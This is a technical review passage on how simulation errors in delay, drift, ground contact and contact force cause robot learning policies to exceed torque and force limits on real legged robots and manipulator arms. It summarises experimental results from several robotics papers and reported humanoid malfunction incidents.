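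**Drift** is error that accumulates over time. A robot's motion sensor measures acceleration, and software adds up those measurements to estimate the body's speed. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² becomes a speed error of 0.5 m/s within ten seconds unless something corrects it. On legged robots, the software usually corrects the estimate by treating a foot on the ground as stationary, so the estimate becomes wrong when the foot slips. If the estimated speed is too low, the policy will command faster motion, which takes more torque and leaves less in reserve for balance.

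Some teams avoid readings that drift. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a small quadruped directly on hardware and left its compass heading out of the policy's inputs because that reading drifts. Kordos and colleagues located their Go2 with an external motion-capture system, partly to avoid drift. Their hardware results therefore don't show how often the robot would exceed its limits when it has to estimate its own position.

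Drift also shifts the terrain map that a robot builds as it walks, so a foot may meet a step earlier than the policy expects. Depth cameras also leave gaps in their images, which Imai and colleagues filled with the camera's maximum range of 10 metres. This made parts of an obstacle look like open space. To prepare the policy for this, they set 3 to 30 random pixels in each simulated image to 10 metres.

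### Readings out of step and delays that vary

A robot's sensors also run at different rates. Imai and colleagues' A1 robot received joint readings every 2.5 ms but a depth image only every 33 ms, and the images took longer to process. The policy therefore combined the current position of the legs with an older view of the obstacles, whereas in an ordinary simulator both come from the same moment.

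Their remedy, multi-modal delay randomization, delays the two kinds of reading separately during training. For the joints and body sensors, the simulator draws a delay $\Delta$ of up to 40 ms at the start of each episode and blends the two stored readings closest to that age. *QuadKAN* (2025), which still uses the method, writes it as

$$\tilde{s}_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-k} + \alpha\,s_{t-k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of whole simulation steps in the delay and $\alpha$ is the remaining fraction of a step. With steps of 2.5 ms, a delay of 21 ms is 8.4 steps, so the policy receives 60% of the reading from 8 steps ago and 40% of the one from 9 steps ago. For the camera, the simulator keeps the last 16 images in four groups of four and shows the policy one random image from each group.

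In outdoor tests with boxes and trees, the A1 travelled 1.4 to 1.9 times as far with this training as without it. Among densely placed boxes, it hit obstacles 0.9 times per run with the training and 1.0 times without it. In the other three settings, the two rates were equal. The robot therefore collided less per metre, but the training did not clearly make a run safer.

Imai and colleagues also trained a policy with a constant delay and compared it with one trained on random delays, in a simulation with moving obstacles. The constant-delay policy travelled 87% as far but spent 546 time steps touching obstacles, compared with 84 for the random-delay policy.

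A constant delay is easier to learn than a varying one. If every command takes effect three steps late, a policy that remembers its last three commands has the information it needs to predict where the robot will be. Haarnoja and colleagues found that latency seriously slowed learning on their robot, and gave the policy its last five observations and actions to compensate. With a varying delay, the policy also has to infer which commands have already taken effect. But memory can also contribute to instability. In the ANYmal C experiments, a policy that used a recurrent network and was trained on variants of only one robot sometimes began to tip over before catching itself. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* attributes this to such networks learning the simulator's dynamics too closely.

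Teams now often combine both kinds of delay. Atanassov and colleagues sampled a delay of up to 40 ms for each training episode and varied it by up to 5 ms at each step. Their Go1 then jumped 60 cm much as it had in simulation, but its peak torques at take-off differed from the simulated ones, which the team attributes mainly to the motor model. A robot can therefore reproduce the simulated movement but need different torques to do it.

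In *CALF* (2026), Purves and Liò compared constant and varying delay over a real network, although the task was simulated. A policy on one computer balanced a virtual pole on a cart simulated on another, for at most 500 time steps. They trained policies under five conditions and tested them over a deliberately degraded Wi-Fi link, with a median delay of 82 ms, 10% of messages lost, and 5% of delays above 153 ms.

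| Condition during training | Average steps balanced on degraded Wi-Fi |
|---|---|
| No delay or loss | 92 |
| Constant delay of 50 ms | 275 |
| Random delay, no fixed part | 315 |
| 10% of messages lost | 308 |
| Delay, variation and loss combined | 378 |

Purves and Liò conclude that variation and lost messages do more harm than a constant delay. The advantage of the combined training is clear, but the ranking of the individual causes is less certain. In another experiment, training with a constant 50 ms delay gave 218 steps on the same link, so results for one condition can differ between experiments by more than the gap between 275 and 315. Training with a constant 80 ms delay, which is closer to the link's actual delay, might also have done better than training with 50 ms.

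Policies can handle long and irregular delays if their training includes them. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) tested a remotely operated Franka arm with delays that varied between 90 and 290 ms. The average position error was 45 mm on the real arm and 37 mm in simulation. The learned policy only added small corrections to a conventional controller, which limited the harm it could do. A 45 mm error could still make the arm hit something in a cluttered workspace.

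For robots near their physical limits, rare long delays may matter more than the average. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that a racing car can suddenly lose stability once the delay passes a threshold, and that whether this happens often depends on the worst delays. At 20 m/s, a car travels one metre during a 50 ms delay. They offer no new measurements, but the K1's drop from 98.5 to 56.0% between 20 and 40 ms is the kind of threshold they describe. They recommend that developers publish the full distribution of delays, including the slowest 1 and 5%. In *SLIM*, for example, the Wi-Fi link usually had a delay of only 5 ms, but the team judged its spikes to 100 ms unacceptable for low-level motor control.

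## Ground contact, self-collision and falls in legged robots

A foot can touch down at the wrong moment, even when the sensors and motors respond on time, if the ground is higher, softer or more slippery than in the simulator. Bao and colleagues warn that even small errors in contact stiffness, friction or terrain shape change the forces on the feet and the timing of the gait, which can make a robot with a stable walking policy fall. Wear and moisture also change real surfaces, so a simulator that matches a floor at first may become inaccurate within weeks.

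### What simulators leave out of a footstep

**Ground stiffness** largely determines the peak force of a landing. Suppose a foot with an effective mass $m$ lands at speed $v$ on ground that acts like a spring of stiffness $k$. The ground stops the foot when the spring has absorbed all its energy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad F_{\max} = kx = v\sqrt{km}$$

where $x$ is how far the ground gives way. A 5 kg foot landing at 0.5 m/s meets a peak force of 500 N if the stiffness is 200,000 N/m, but only 250 N if it is 50,000 N/m. A simulated floor that is four times too soft therefore halves the impact.

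The foot's change in momentum is the same on both floors, so a simulator can predict the motion after a landing correctly and still get the peak force wrong. *CLASH* (2026) notes that modern simulators generally give a useful approximation of the state after an impact. But whether a gearbox survives the impact depends on the peak force.

**Bounce** increases the impact impulse. A foot of mass $m$ that lands at speed $v$ and stops delivers an impulse of $mv$, while one that rebounds at 30% of its landing speed delivers 1.3 times as much. With the same 30% rebound, a free foot landing at 0.5 m/s would also stay in the air for about 30 ms, during which it could neither push nor grip. A leg pressing downward shortens this time. MuJoCo's soft contacts would not reproduce this bounce.

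Modeling the ground as perfectly rigid can also produce unrealistic forces. *Dynamics, stability, and energy efficiency of an energy-recycling rimless wheel* (2026) simulates a hub with spokes for legs, a standard simplified model of walking. When a second foot touched down, the rigid-contact equations briefly made the ground pull on a foot, which a real floor cannot do. The paper attributes this to the contact model and recommends modeling ground that yields under the foot and can only push.

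*Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) compared several MuJoCo ground models with measurements from a legged robot on sand. Rigid ground gave the wrong walking speed and did not let the feet sink. Softer contacts could match how deep the feet sank, but only after tuning, and they overestimated the speed. A model based on the resistance of sand best matched speed and sinking together.

A foot starts to tip when its centre of pressure, the average point at which the ground pushes on it, reaches the edge of the sole. A rigid-body physics engine may represent a flat sole by a few contact points that appear or disappear between time steps. If the heel points disappear for one time step, the simulated centre of pressure jumps to the toes even though the foot has not moved.

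*TactileStep* (2026) reduces this problem by spreading the total force over 60 points on each sole. Points closer to the terrain receive more force. Other things being equal, the farthest point's initial weight is one-fiftieth of the nearest point's. When a humanoid walked down stairs, the force, the contact area and the distance of the centre of pressure from the edge followed similar trends in simulation and on the robot, though differences remained.

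### Why an early footfall causes a torque spike

A stiff PD controller turns a small timing error into a large torque. Suppose a leg joint is turning at 2 rad/s towards a moving target, and its controller has a stiffness of 400 N·m per radian and a damping of 5 N·m per rad/s. The foot is descending at 0.25 m/s when it hits a 1 cm bump, so it lands 40 ms early and the joint stops.

The damping term, which had been subtracting 10 N·m, disappears at once. If the target keeps moving for the remaining 40 ms, the position error grows by 0.08 rad, which adds another 32 N·m. The motor then pushes the foot into the bump with 42 N·m more torque. At a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, the increase would be only 18 N·m. A policy that runs 50 times a second can change the target about twice in this time, but it may not react usefully if it has never trained on bumps.

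A late footfall is dangerous because it gives the body more time to fall. If nothing else supports the body, another 40 ms of falling adds about 0.4 m/s to its downward speed, which would nearly double the impact force in the earlier example. In walking, the other foot usually carries some of the weight, so the increase is smaller.

Engineers who program robots to follow planned motions have also long had to deal with impacts that come earlier or later than planned. *Impact Invariant Control with Applications to Bipedal Locomotion* (2021) explains that the planned joint speeds jump at the planned moment of impact, while the real speeds jump at the actual one. Between the two moments, the controller responds to a large speed error that would disappear without any correction. *Quadratic Programming-based Reference Spreading Control for Dual-Arm Robotic Manipulation* (2023) warns that the resulting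 torque peaks can cause vibration, damage the robot or destabilise it.

An impact changes the joint speeds only in certain combinations, so a controller can ignore speed errors in those combinations for a short time around the landing and keep correcting the rest. *Impact-Invariant Control* (2023) applies this method to the two-legged robot Cassie, and its calculations are fast enough to run a thousand times a second. In *Impact-Aware Control using Time-Invariant Reference Spreading* (2024), the controller instead switches to a different planned motion when the robot detects the impact. Ordinary learned policies include neither method unless engineers add it.

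### A humanoid steps on a one-centimetre obstacle

In *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023), Kim, Berseth and colleagues tested whether removing the PD controller would help. They trained two kinds of walking policy on flat ground for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100 kg humanoid. The position policy output target angles for a PD controller, while the torque policy output motor torques directly. They then placed a box 1 cm high in the robot's path.

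In simulation, the position policy's ankle torque rose abruptly when the foot met the box, and the robot eventually lost its balance. With the torque policy, the ankle torque had no such peak and the robot walked over the box. On the real robot, the position policy again produced the larger impact force and the robot lost its balance, while with the torque policy it crossed. The team published torque traces only from the simulation and did not report the size of the impact force on the real obstacle or the number of attempts.

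When the robot walked on flat ground at 0.2 m/s with the position policy, its foot struck the ground with about 1,800 N, or 1.8 times the robot's weight, compared with less than 1,400 N in simulation. The robot stamped its feet, and its footfalls gradually drifted out of time with the simulated ones. With the torque policy, the real and simulated forces were very similar. The position policy would therefore have stayed within a contact-force limit of 1,500 N in simulation but exceeded it on the robot, even without an obstacle.

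Stiffness seems to explain much of the difference. Kim and colleagues trained further position policies with softer PD controllers and sent each over the simulated box at 25 walking speeds:

| Stiffness, as a fraction of the team's standard setting | Runs without a fall |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 15 of 25 |
| 1/16 | 18 of 25 |
| 1/32 | 22 of 25 |
| 1/64 | 22 of 25 |
| 1/128 | 25 of 25 |
| Torque policy, no PD controller | 25 of 25 |

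The softest position policy did as well as the torque policy. But a soft controller follows its targets poorly, and the robot needed half the standard stiffness to learn to run, failing at a quarter and an eighth. Softening the joints to limit impact forces may therefore prevent fast motion.

The torque policy's advantage was also modest when the team varied the whole robot model. Across 4,870 simulated robots with altered masses, friction, delay, leg length and other properties, the torque policy kept 74% upright and the position policy 71%. The position policy was more sensitive to errors in leg length, which make the foot land early or late, but less sensitive to errors in mass and motor strength.

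The torque policy ran on the real TOCABI robot at 250, 125 and 62.5 updates a second, although Ha and colleagues consider 1,000 necessary for direct torque control. The robot's 100:1 gears and slow walk may have made the lower rates easier to use. Policies that output target angles are still common, including in the humanoid projects below.

### Getting up with the wrong body shape

A walking robot normally touches the ground only with its feet, so engineers often simplify the collision shape, which the physics engine uses to detect contact, for the rest of its body. This reduces computing time, because a humanoid with 30 rigid parts has 435 pairs that could in principle touch, and each check is faster with simpler shapes. But if the simplified shape omits part of a forearm, the simulated arm can swing through a space where the real arm hits the thigh. Self-collisions can also have other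 causes, such as the poor torque tracking that made HRP-5P's feet hit each other.

The simplification matters more when the whole body touches the ground. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how humanoid robots can stand up after a fall. This is a practical problem. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American competition, robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of those falls.

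The HumanUP method trains a Unitree G1 in two stages. In the first, the robot has simplified collision shapes and weak penalties on torque and speed, and it learns a motion that gets it up in less than a second. HumanUP then slows this motion to eight seconds. In the second stage, a new policy learns to copy the slower motion with the full collision shapes, stronger penalties, and varied terrain and starting positions. Slowing the motion by a factor of four instead of eight led to large torques and joint speeds, while a factor of ten prevented the policy from learning. The simulator ran 1,000 physics steps a second to capture the many contacts.

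To compare policies, He and colleagues compute a torque safety score between 0 and 1:

$$S = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar r - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{80}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average torque as a fraction of each joint's limit, and $p_{80}$ is the share of readings above 80% of the limit. If the joints average 12% of their limits and exceed the 80% threshold in 2% of readings, the score is 0.93. A second score applies the same formula to joint angles. The following results are for getting up from the back:

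| Policy | Simulated success | Torque score | Joint-range score | Real G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method designed for animated characters | 92.6% | 0.72 | 0.73 | Not tried, judged unsafe |
| HumanUP, first stage only | 24.8% | 0.57 | 0.67 | Not tried, judged unsafe |
| HumanUP, simplified shapes in both stages | 93.95% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 of 5 on flat ground |
| Full HumanUP | 95.3% | 0.93 | 0.78 | 78.3% across six terrains |

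In simulation, the animation method, which another team published in 2022, succeeded almost as often as HumanUP. But the robot's joints jittered constantly, and it kept jumping after it had stood up. The HumanUP team therefore did not run the method on the G1. This was a sensible precaution, but it means nobody measured what the policy would have done to the robot.

The scores reflect sustained strain better than rare violations. If one reading in a thousand reached 150% of the torque limit, the torque score would fall by only about 0.001. A policy could damage a gear with such a spike and still score 0.93. To check whether a policy stays within its limits, engineers also need the highest torque it reached.

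The policy trained on simplified shapes is the more troubling case because its simulation scores did not reveal the problem, even though the researchers ran all the simulated tests with the full shapes. They believe the real contacts differed from those the policy had learned to rely on. This is plausible but does not explain why the policy worked with the full shapes in simulation. Some other contact error, such as in friction or stiffness, may have combined with the effects of the simplified training. Five trials are few, but a policy that worked half the time would fail all five only about 3% of the time. The team does not report torques or forces from these failures, so the trials show that the policy failed the task but not whether the robot exceeded its limits.

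The full HumanUP method got the robot up in 78.3% of attempts across concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. The manufacturer's own controller, which replays a fixed motion, succeeded in 41.7%. It also heated the arm motors much more, because it pushes the body up with the arms, whose torque limit is less than a third of the legs'. HumanUP rolled the robot from its front onto its back in 98.3% of attempts. The robot still fell on the slope when a foot landed badly, and on snow when its feet slipped.

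### Failure modes in AGILE

Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, describe similar problems across several skills. AGILE is an open-source toolkit for training humanoids in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot simulator, and then checking them in MuJoCo, another simulator. The team used it to make the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 walk and stand up, and the G1 dance. They attribute failures during development mainly to inaccurate motor models and contact dynamics, and to policies too aggressive for real motors to follow.

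They do not say how often each occurred or which contact errors mattered. They do report that policies that repeatedly exceeded joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed in MuJoCo, so they used these violations as a signal for further training. They also warn that high damping in the simulated joints can hide an aggressive policy. The damping absorbs the jerks, so the motion looks smooth until the policy runs on a robot with less damping.

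To reduce jerky commands, Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for large changes in a policy's output when its sensor readings change slightly. The dancing policy completed the dance on the real G1 whether or not it was trained with this penalty, but without it the motors oscillated audibly. In MuJoCo, the penalty reduced joint acceleration, jerk, high-frequency motion and joint-limit violations, with larger reductions when the sensors were noisier. They had no motion-capture system and judged the hardware runs by eye, so their evidence that limit violations fell comes from simulation.

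### Falls and thrashing in public

The many videos of humanoids falling or flailing seldom help to identify simulator errors. In the best-known case, from May 2025, a Unitree H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory suddenly began to swing its limbs. According to heise's *Malfunction*, two engineers dodged the blows and switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt. The article suggests a programming error. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats another theory, that the tether at the robot's head disturbed its balance and the robot reacted as if it were falling. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation, and the cause is not established.

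In July 2025, a robot belonging to REK, an American robot-fighting company, thrashed in its harness until the supporting crane fell over. Its operator, Cix Liv, blamed human error, writing that the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground, according to Futurism. This explanation is physically plausible but unconfirmed. A policy trained to correct its balance by pushing against the floor might keep making larger leg movements when they no longer had the usual effect. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the clip of the incident, and the two reports disagree about whether the robot was a G1 or an H1.

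Other incidents have no established cause either. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou, and the company had not commented when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) appeared. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) records robots that hit barriers, thrashed or broke at the waist around the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, but gives no cause more specific than technical failures. Tesla did not explain why an Optimus robot fell backwards in Miami in December 2025, according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025). Some observers suspected that a remote operator had taken off a headset.

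Qualcomm blamed a brief communication fault for its humanoid's collapse on stage at the Computex trade fair in 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted by John in *This video of an AI robot collapsing mid-presentation gets funnier*, the fault triggered a controlled shutdown that lowered the robot to its knees. By that account, the collapse was a safety response and had nothing to do with simulated contact.

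## Collisions and excessive contact forces in manipulation

When a robot arm touches something, an error of one millimetre can be enough to exceed a force limit. An arm that is holding a position acts like a spring. If an object blocks the hand short of its target, the arm pushes against the object with a force of

$$F = k\,x$$

where $x$ is the remaining distance to the target and $k$ is the stiffness. With an error of 1 mm, an arm with a stiffness of 50 N/mm pushes with 50 N, and one with a stiffness of 1 N/mm pushes with 1 N. If a simulated table is a millimetre too low, the error barely matters for the soft arm but can take the stiff one over its limit.

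### Stiff arms and compliant control

Conventional industrial arms follow their position targets rigidly, which makes them precise. Factories often hold parts in custom fixtures, so the targets are accurate and the stiffness does no harm. A learned policy usually relies on a camera's less accurate estimate of where things are. Many research teams therefore use compliant control, in which software makes the arm behave like a softer spring. One form, impedance control, computes a force from the position error, much as a PD controller computes a torque. Another, admittance control, measures the contact force and moves the target to relieve it.

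The largest steady force depends on the controller's stiffness and on how far ahead of the hand the policy may place its target. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies with stiffnesses of 0.4 to 0.8 N/mm and a maximum target distance of 16 to 25 mm. The commanded force was capped at 6.4 to 20 N, depending on the combination.

Low stiffness makes the arm less accurate. At a stiffness of 0.6 N/mm, 5 N of friction holds the hand about 8 mm from its target. To push a connector into place with 15 N, the policy has to set the target 25 mm beyond the point of contact. If the connector suddenly gives way, the hand jumps towards that target.

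Like other feedback, compliant control does little to reduce the initial peak force of a collision. This peak follows the formula for a landing foot, $v\sqrt{km}$, where $k$ is now the stiffness of the touching surfaces. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg that hits a surface with a stiffness of 50 N/mm at 0.1 m/s produces a peak of about 39 N. A rubber pad that lowers the contact stiffness to 5 N/mm reduces the peak to about 12 N.

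### Where the position errors come from

**Object pose** (position and orientation) is often the largest source of error. In *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Kataoka, Ghasemipour and colleagues (2022) tracked small blocks with three cameras and set the standard deviation of the simulated position error to 10 mm to match their recordings. A 10 mm error produces 10 N of force at a stiffness of 1 N/mm, and would produce 500 N at 50 N/mm if nothing stopped the arm first.

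**Contact timing** adds to this because, as with an early footfall, the target may keep moving into the obstacle until the policy's next decision. At 50 mm/s, the target can move up to 3.3 mm further if the policy runs 15 times a second, and up to 12.5 mm if it runs four times a second.

Geometry matters most when parts fit tightly. *Factory* (Narang, Storey and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier simulations of rigid assembly typically left 0.5 to 10 mm of clearance, whereas a real 4 mm peg has about 0.1 mm. In a simulated hole with 1 mm of clearance, a peg can be half a millimetre off centre without touching the wall, but the same error would press a real peg against the rim.

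**Friction** changes how hard a gripper must squeeze. Two fingers can hold an object of mass $m$ only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $N$ the force of each finger. A 0.5 kg object needs 4.9 N per finger at a coefficient of 0.5 and 9.8 N at 0.25. If the simulated surface is too grippy, the robot drops the object. If engineers train the policy to cope with the most slippery case, it may crush something fragile that needed only half the force.

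### Two arms that stopped when they pressed too hard

In 2022, Kataoka and colleagues trained two xArm6 arms in MuJoCo to pick up two magnetic blocks and join them. On the real robots, they encountered faults in which excessive force stopped the arm. This could happen, for example, when the arm pushed a gripped block into the table. The team therefore computed the force of every simulated contact and reduced the reward whenever one exceeded a limit. They also limited joint speed and acceleration and added noise to the block positions and joint accelerations.

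With these changes, the real arms joined the blocks or brought them within 10 mm of each other in 13 of 20 trials. Without them, the arms never succeeded. But the changes increased the training needed to reach 90% success in simulation from 280 million steps to 1.8 billion. The team tested the changes together, so the force penalty's contribution is unclear. The robots also ran safety software that altered commands likely to cause a collision, so the policy was not solely responsible for avoiding collisions.

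The following year, the team gave the arms a harder task, joining three blocks into a U. In *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023) set one force limit for all contacts and a stricter one for a block pressed against the floor. Policies trained with a floor limit of 3.0 or more, in the simulator's units, frequently caused electrical faults on the real arms. The team chose 2.5. They also measured how the limit affected learning:

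| Limit on block-to-floor force | Training steps to reach 90% success |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | 840 million |
| 3.75 | 1,030 million |
| 2.5 | 1,220 million |
| 1.5 | 1,420 million |
| 1.0 | Under 10% success after 3 billion |

Training was even more sensitive to the limit on all contacts. Tightening it from 5.0 to 4.0 tripled the training time to 2.6 billion steps, and at 3.0 the policy didn't learn the task. The exact figures are uncertain because the team ran each setting at most twice and kept the better run.

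The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of simulated trials and in 10 of 20 real ones. A real trial ended if a fault occurred or an operator stopped the robots to prevent damage, but the paper does not say how many of the ten failures ended for either reason. Its only evidence of force violations is that looser limits often caused faults, and it gives no rate for these. This also shows that the team needed the real robot to find a suitable limit for the simulator.

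### A force threshold that the policy can read

Noseworthy and colleagues made the limit an input to the policy, so that an operator can change it without retraining. During training, the simulator draws a threshold $F_{\text{th}}$ between 5 and 10 N for each episode and penalises any contact force $F$ above it:

$$R = -\beta\,\max(0,\ |F| - F_{\text{th}})$$

The policy also receives a noisy measurement of the contact force. The simulator varies the controller's stiffness, which is not an input to the policy, so the policy has to use the measured force to determine how far to move. The simulator also varies the friction of the parts and sometimes subtracts up to 5 N from the commanded force to imitate joint friction.

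The team tested the method on a Franka arm with three tasks: inserting an 8 mm peg, meshing a gear with its neighbours, and starting a nut on a bolt. They added errors of up to 5 mm to the position of the fixed part. Each entry below gives the success rate and average peak force over 45 real trials.

| Policy | Peg | Gear | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full *FORGE* | 84%, 12.8 N | 98%, 15.1 N | 69%, 14.5 N |
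| No force penalty, medium stiffness | 71%, 16.6 N | 73%, 15.7 N | Nut always slipped |
| No force penalty, low stiffness | 64%, 11.9 N | 82%, 11.0 N | Nut always slipped |
| IndustReal | 82%, 21.2 N | 87%, 20.5 N | 36%, 22.3 N |

*FORGE* used less force than IndustReal, the earlier assembly system that penalises penetration, and did better on the gear and the nut. But its average peak forces were all above 10 N, the highest threshold used in training, so the threshold works more as a target for typical force than as a hard limit. Noseworthy and colleagues report that the policy stayed within a 7.5 N threshold in a separate test with five levels of stiffness, but they judged this by the mean force of each trial.

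The peaks may occur because a policy can earn more total reward by accepting this penalty than by avoiding it, as with the torque penalty on the ANYmal policy. On the gear task, exceeding the threshold by 5 N for one step reduces the reward by 0.25, while completing the task earns a bonus of 1. In the rows without the penalty, softening the controller also lowered the peak force, but those policies succeeded less often.

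IndustReal shows how far simulated and real forces can differ. It used a soft controller in simulation, which never applied more than 3 N, and a stiffer one on the robot, which could apply 15 N or more. A check against a 10 N limit would have passed every time in simulation. The change of controller caused this difference, so it is not evidence of an error in the contact solver.

A low threshold can also make a task impossible. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a robot on a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 N to insert. The robot started with a threshold of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt it classified as unsuccessful. It inserted the buckle in all ten tests, nine times on the third attempt, at 17.5 N. The other test counted as a success on the second attempt, at 12.5 N, although the force must have exceeded the threshold by about 2.5 N.

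### Failed tasks and exceeded limits

A success rate alone does not show whether a policy stays within a force limit. A robot may seat a peg while pressing twice as hard as it should, or drop a cup because it gripped it too gently. Some researchers therefore stop a trial when the force gets too high. *FORCA* (2026), which studies a coding agent that writes robot programs rather than a policy trained in simulation, ended any trial in which the force reached 30 N and counted it as a failure. A trial that exceeds the limit then cannot count as a success, but readers can tell these violations from other failures only if the researchers report them separately.

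*TDC* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report them separately. Its method, directional compliance, is based on the idea that a policy can learn in simulation which directions to push or yield in, but not how hard to push. When wiping a whiteboard, for example, the arm should press steadily into the board, move stiffly along it to overcome friction, and tilt freely to follow its surface. These directions depend on the shape of the task, which simulators reproduce well, but a person sets the forces because they depend on friction and contact stiffness.

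The policy learned by imitating 2,000 simulated demonstrations per task. At each moment it predicts the hand's target pose, the orientation of a set of axes, and one of three modes for each axis: constant force, soft position control or stiff position control. An admittance controller on the robot then applies the chosen values, such as 4 N against the whiteboard and 2 N when inserting a peg.

The team tested four tasks on a Franka arm: opening a microwave, inserting a peg, wiping a whiteboard and opening a door. The robot succeeded in 95% of 80 ordinary trials and 90% of 20 trials in which a person pushed or moved the object. Of the six failures, four ended in a safety stop for excessive force, all because the policy had misjudged the orientation of the axes. Even with the force set by hand, an error in direction can make the arm push stiffly against something that cannot move. The success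 rate alone does not distinguish these limit violations from other failures.

Yang and colleagues also compared two existing kinds of policy that take force measurements as input, training each on either real or simulated demonstrations. On the peg and whiteboard tasks, one succeeded in 58% of undisturbed trials when trained on real demonstrations and in 2.5% when trained on simulated ones. The other's success rate fell from 53% to 10%. The simulated forces evidently matched the real ones poorly, but this may not explain the whole drop, because the real and simulated demonstrations also differed in number, camera images and the way the hand moved.

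A softer controller did not solve the problem by itself. With equal stiffness in every direction, a policy that predicts only positions succeeded in about 70% of undisturbed trials at the two higher stiffness settings and 41% at the lowest, where the arm often could not push hard enough. To open a microwave, the arm must be stiff along the door's path and soft across it, which a single stiffness value cannot provide.

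### Equal success with different grip forces

A policy can succeed equally often in simulation and on the robot while using quite different forces. In *Tacinf*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large pretrained robot policies on simulated data and ran them on a real xArm7 with touch sensors in its gripper. The robot had to pick up a drink carton, a Coca-Cola container and a cookie, and was told to grip either firmly or gently. Across eight versions of the policy, success rates in simulation and on the robot correlated at 0.998, or 0.961 without the two versions that never succeeded.

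For four versions, the team also measured the average grip force in both settings:

| Touch input to the policy | Coca-Cola, gentle: simulation | Robot | Cookie, firm: simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertip forces, variant D | 4.5 N | 6.4 N | 24.5 N | 6.9 N |
| Fingertip forces, variant E | 4.7 N | 8.3 N | 25.1 N | 7.6 N |
| Movement of markers in the sensor's gel | 4.7 N | 7.5 N | 25.6 N | 18.6 N |
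| Image from the touch sensor | 5.1 N | 7.0 N | 25.4 N | 18.9 N |

Every trial with a gentle grip on the Coca-Cola succeeded in simulation and on the robot, but all four policies gripped 37 to 76% harder on the robot. All four would have met a 6 N limit on average force in simulation and exceeded it on hardware. With the firm grip on the cookie, the force was lower on the robot than in simulation, by up to 17.7 N, so multiplying every simulated force by one constant would not correct the simulator.

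Some of the difference may be measurement error, as Wu and colleagues warn that the real sensors estimate force imperfectly. The comparison also uses average forces, which do not show short peaks. In a separate simulated test with firm grips, the average force was 31.3 N, while the highest 5% of readings averaged 61.3 N.

Once the gripper's fingers have stopped, the grip force is roughly the stiffness times the distance between the object's surface and the target position inside it. During first contact, the force depends mostly on damping and closing speed. At the simulator's default settings, a target 5 mm inside the object gives a steady force of 10 N (2,000 N/m × 0.005 m), and closing at 0.1 m/s gives about 10 N from damping (100 N·s/m × 0.1 m/s). A team could therefore match the steady force on the robot and still get the force at first contact wrong.

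Other studies found closer agreement between simulated and real forces. In *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) present Dex-X, which reconstructs human hand movements from video and trains a policy to reproduce them in simulation. They ran the policy on a real Franka arm with a five-fingered hand and compared the fingertip forces with those in simulation as the hand picked up a cube. The fingers made contact at similar times, pressed about equally hard and shared the load similarly, although the real readings were noisier. Narang and colleagues found that the forces their nut-and-bolt policies produced in simulation were consistent with published real-world values.

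These results show that simulated contact forces can be realistic, but neither study tests a force limit. Dex-X's comparison covers one fairly simple task, and the paper plots the forces without quantifying the error. During training, the simulator also averaged successive force readings to suppress brief spikes, the readings most likely to exceed a limit. Narang and colleagues did not run their policies on a robot. The findings are also compatible with those of Wu and colleagues, whose firm Coca-Cola grip with variant D averaged 7.7 N in simulation and 8.0 N on the robot, though this agreement may not hold for other objects or grips.

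The hand's position matched the simulation less well than its forces did. The real wrist was on average 2.8 cm from its simulated path, and the error grew from 1.1 cm during the approach to 3.8 cm during the lift. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the compliant arm giving way under load, and partly to object placement and camera errors. In a cluttered space, an arm soft enough to limit contact force could therefore stray into an obstacle. The policy picked up the cube in 28 of 30 trials but cleaned a table with a squeegee in only 16 of 30. Most of the squeegee failures came from failed grasps and from collisions or drops after the grasp. Chen and colleagues count collisions and drops together, so the collision rate is unclear.

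### Correcting one finger at a time

In multi-fingered hands, a small error at one finger can spoil a movement that the others perform correctly. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) fix such errors on the real robot. They first train a policy in simulation for a five-fingered hand with 12 joints. The policy receives the joint positions but no touch data. On the real hand, the policy often released an object at the wrong moment, placed a finger badly or pressed too lightly.

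During a real attempt, an operator selects the faulty finger with a keyboard. The software lowers that finger's stiffness and torque limit so the operator can move it by hand, while the policy continues to control the other fingers. Sensors record the force at each fingertip. When the operator releases the finger, the policy resumes control of it.

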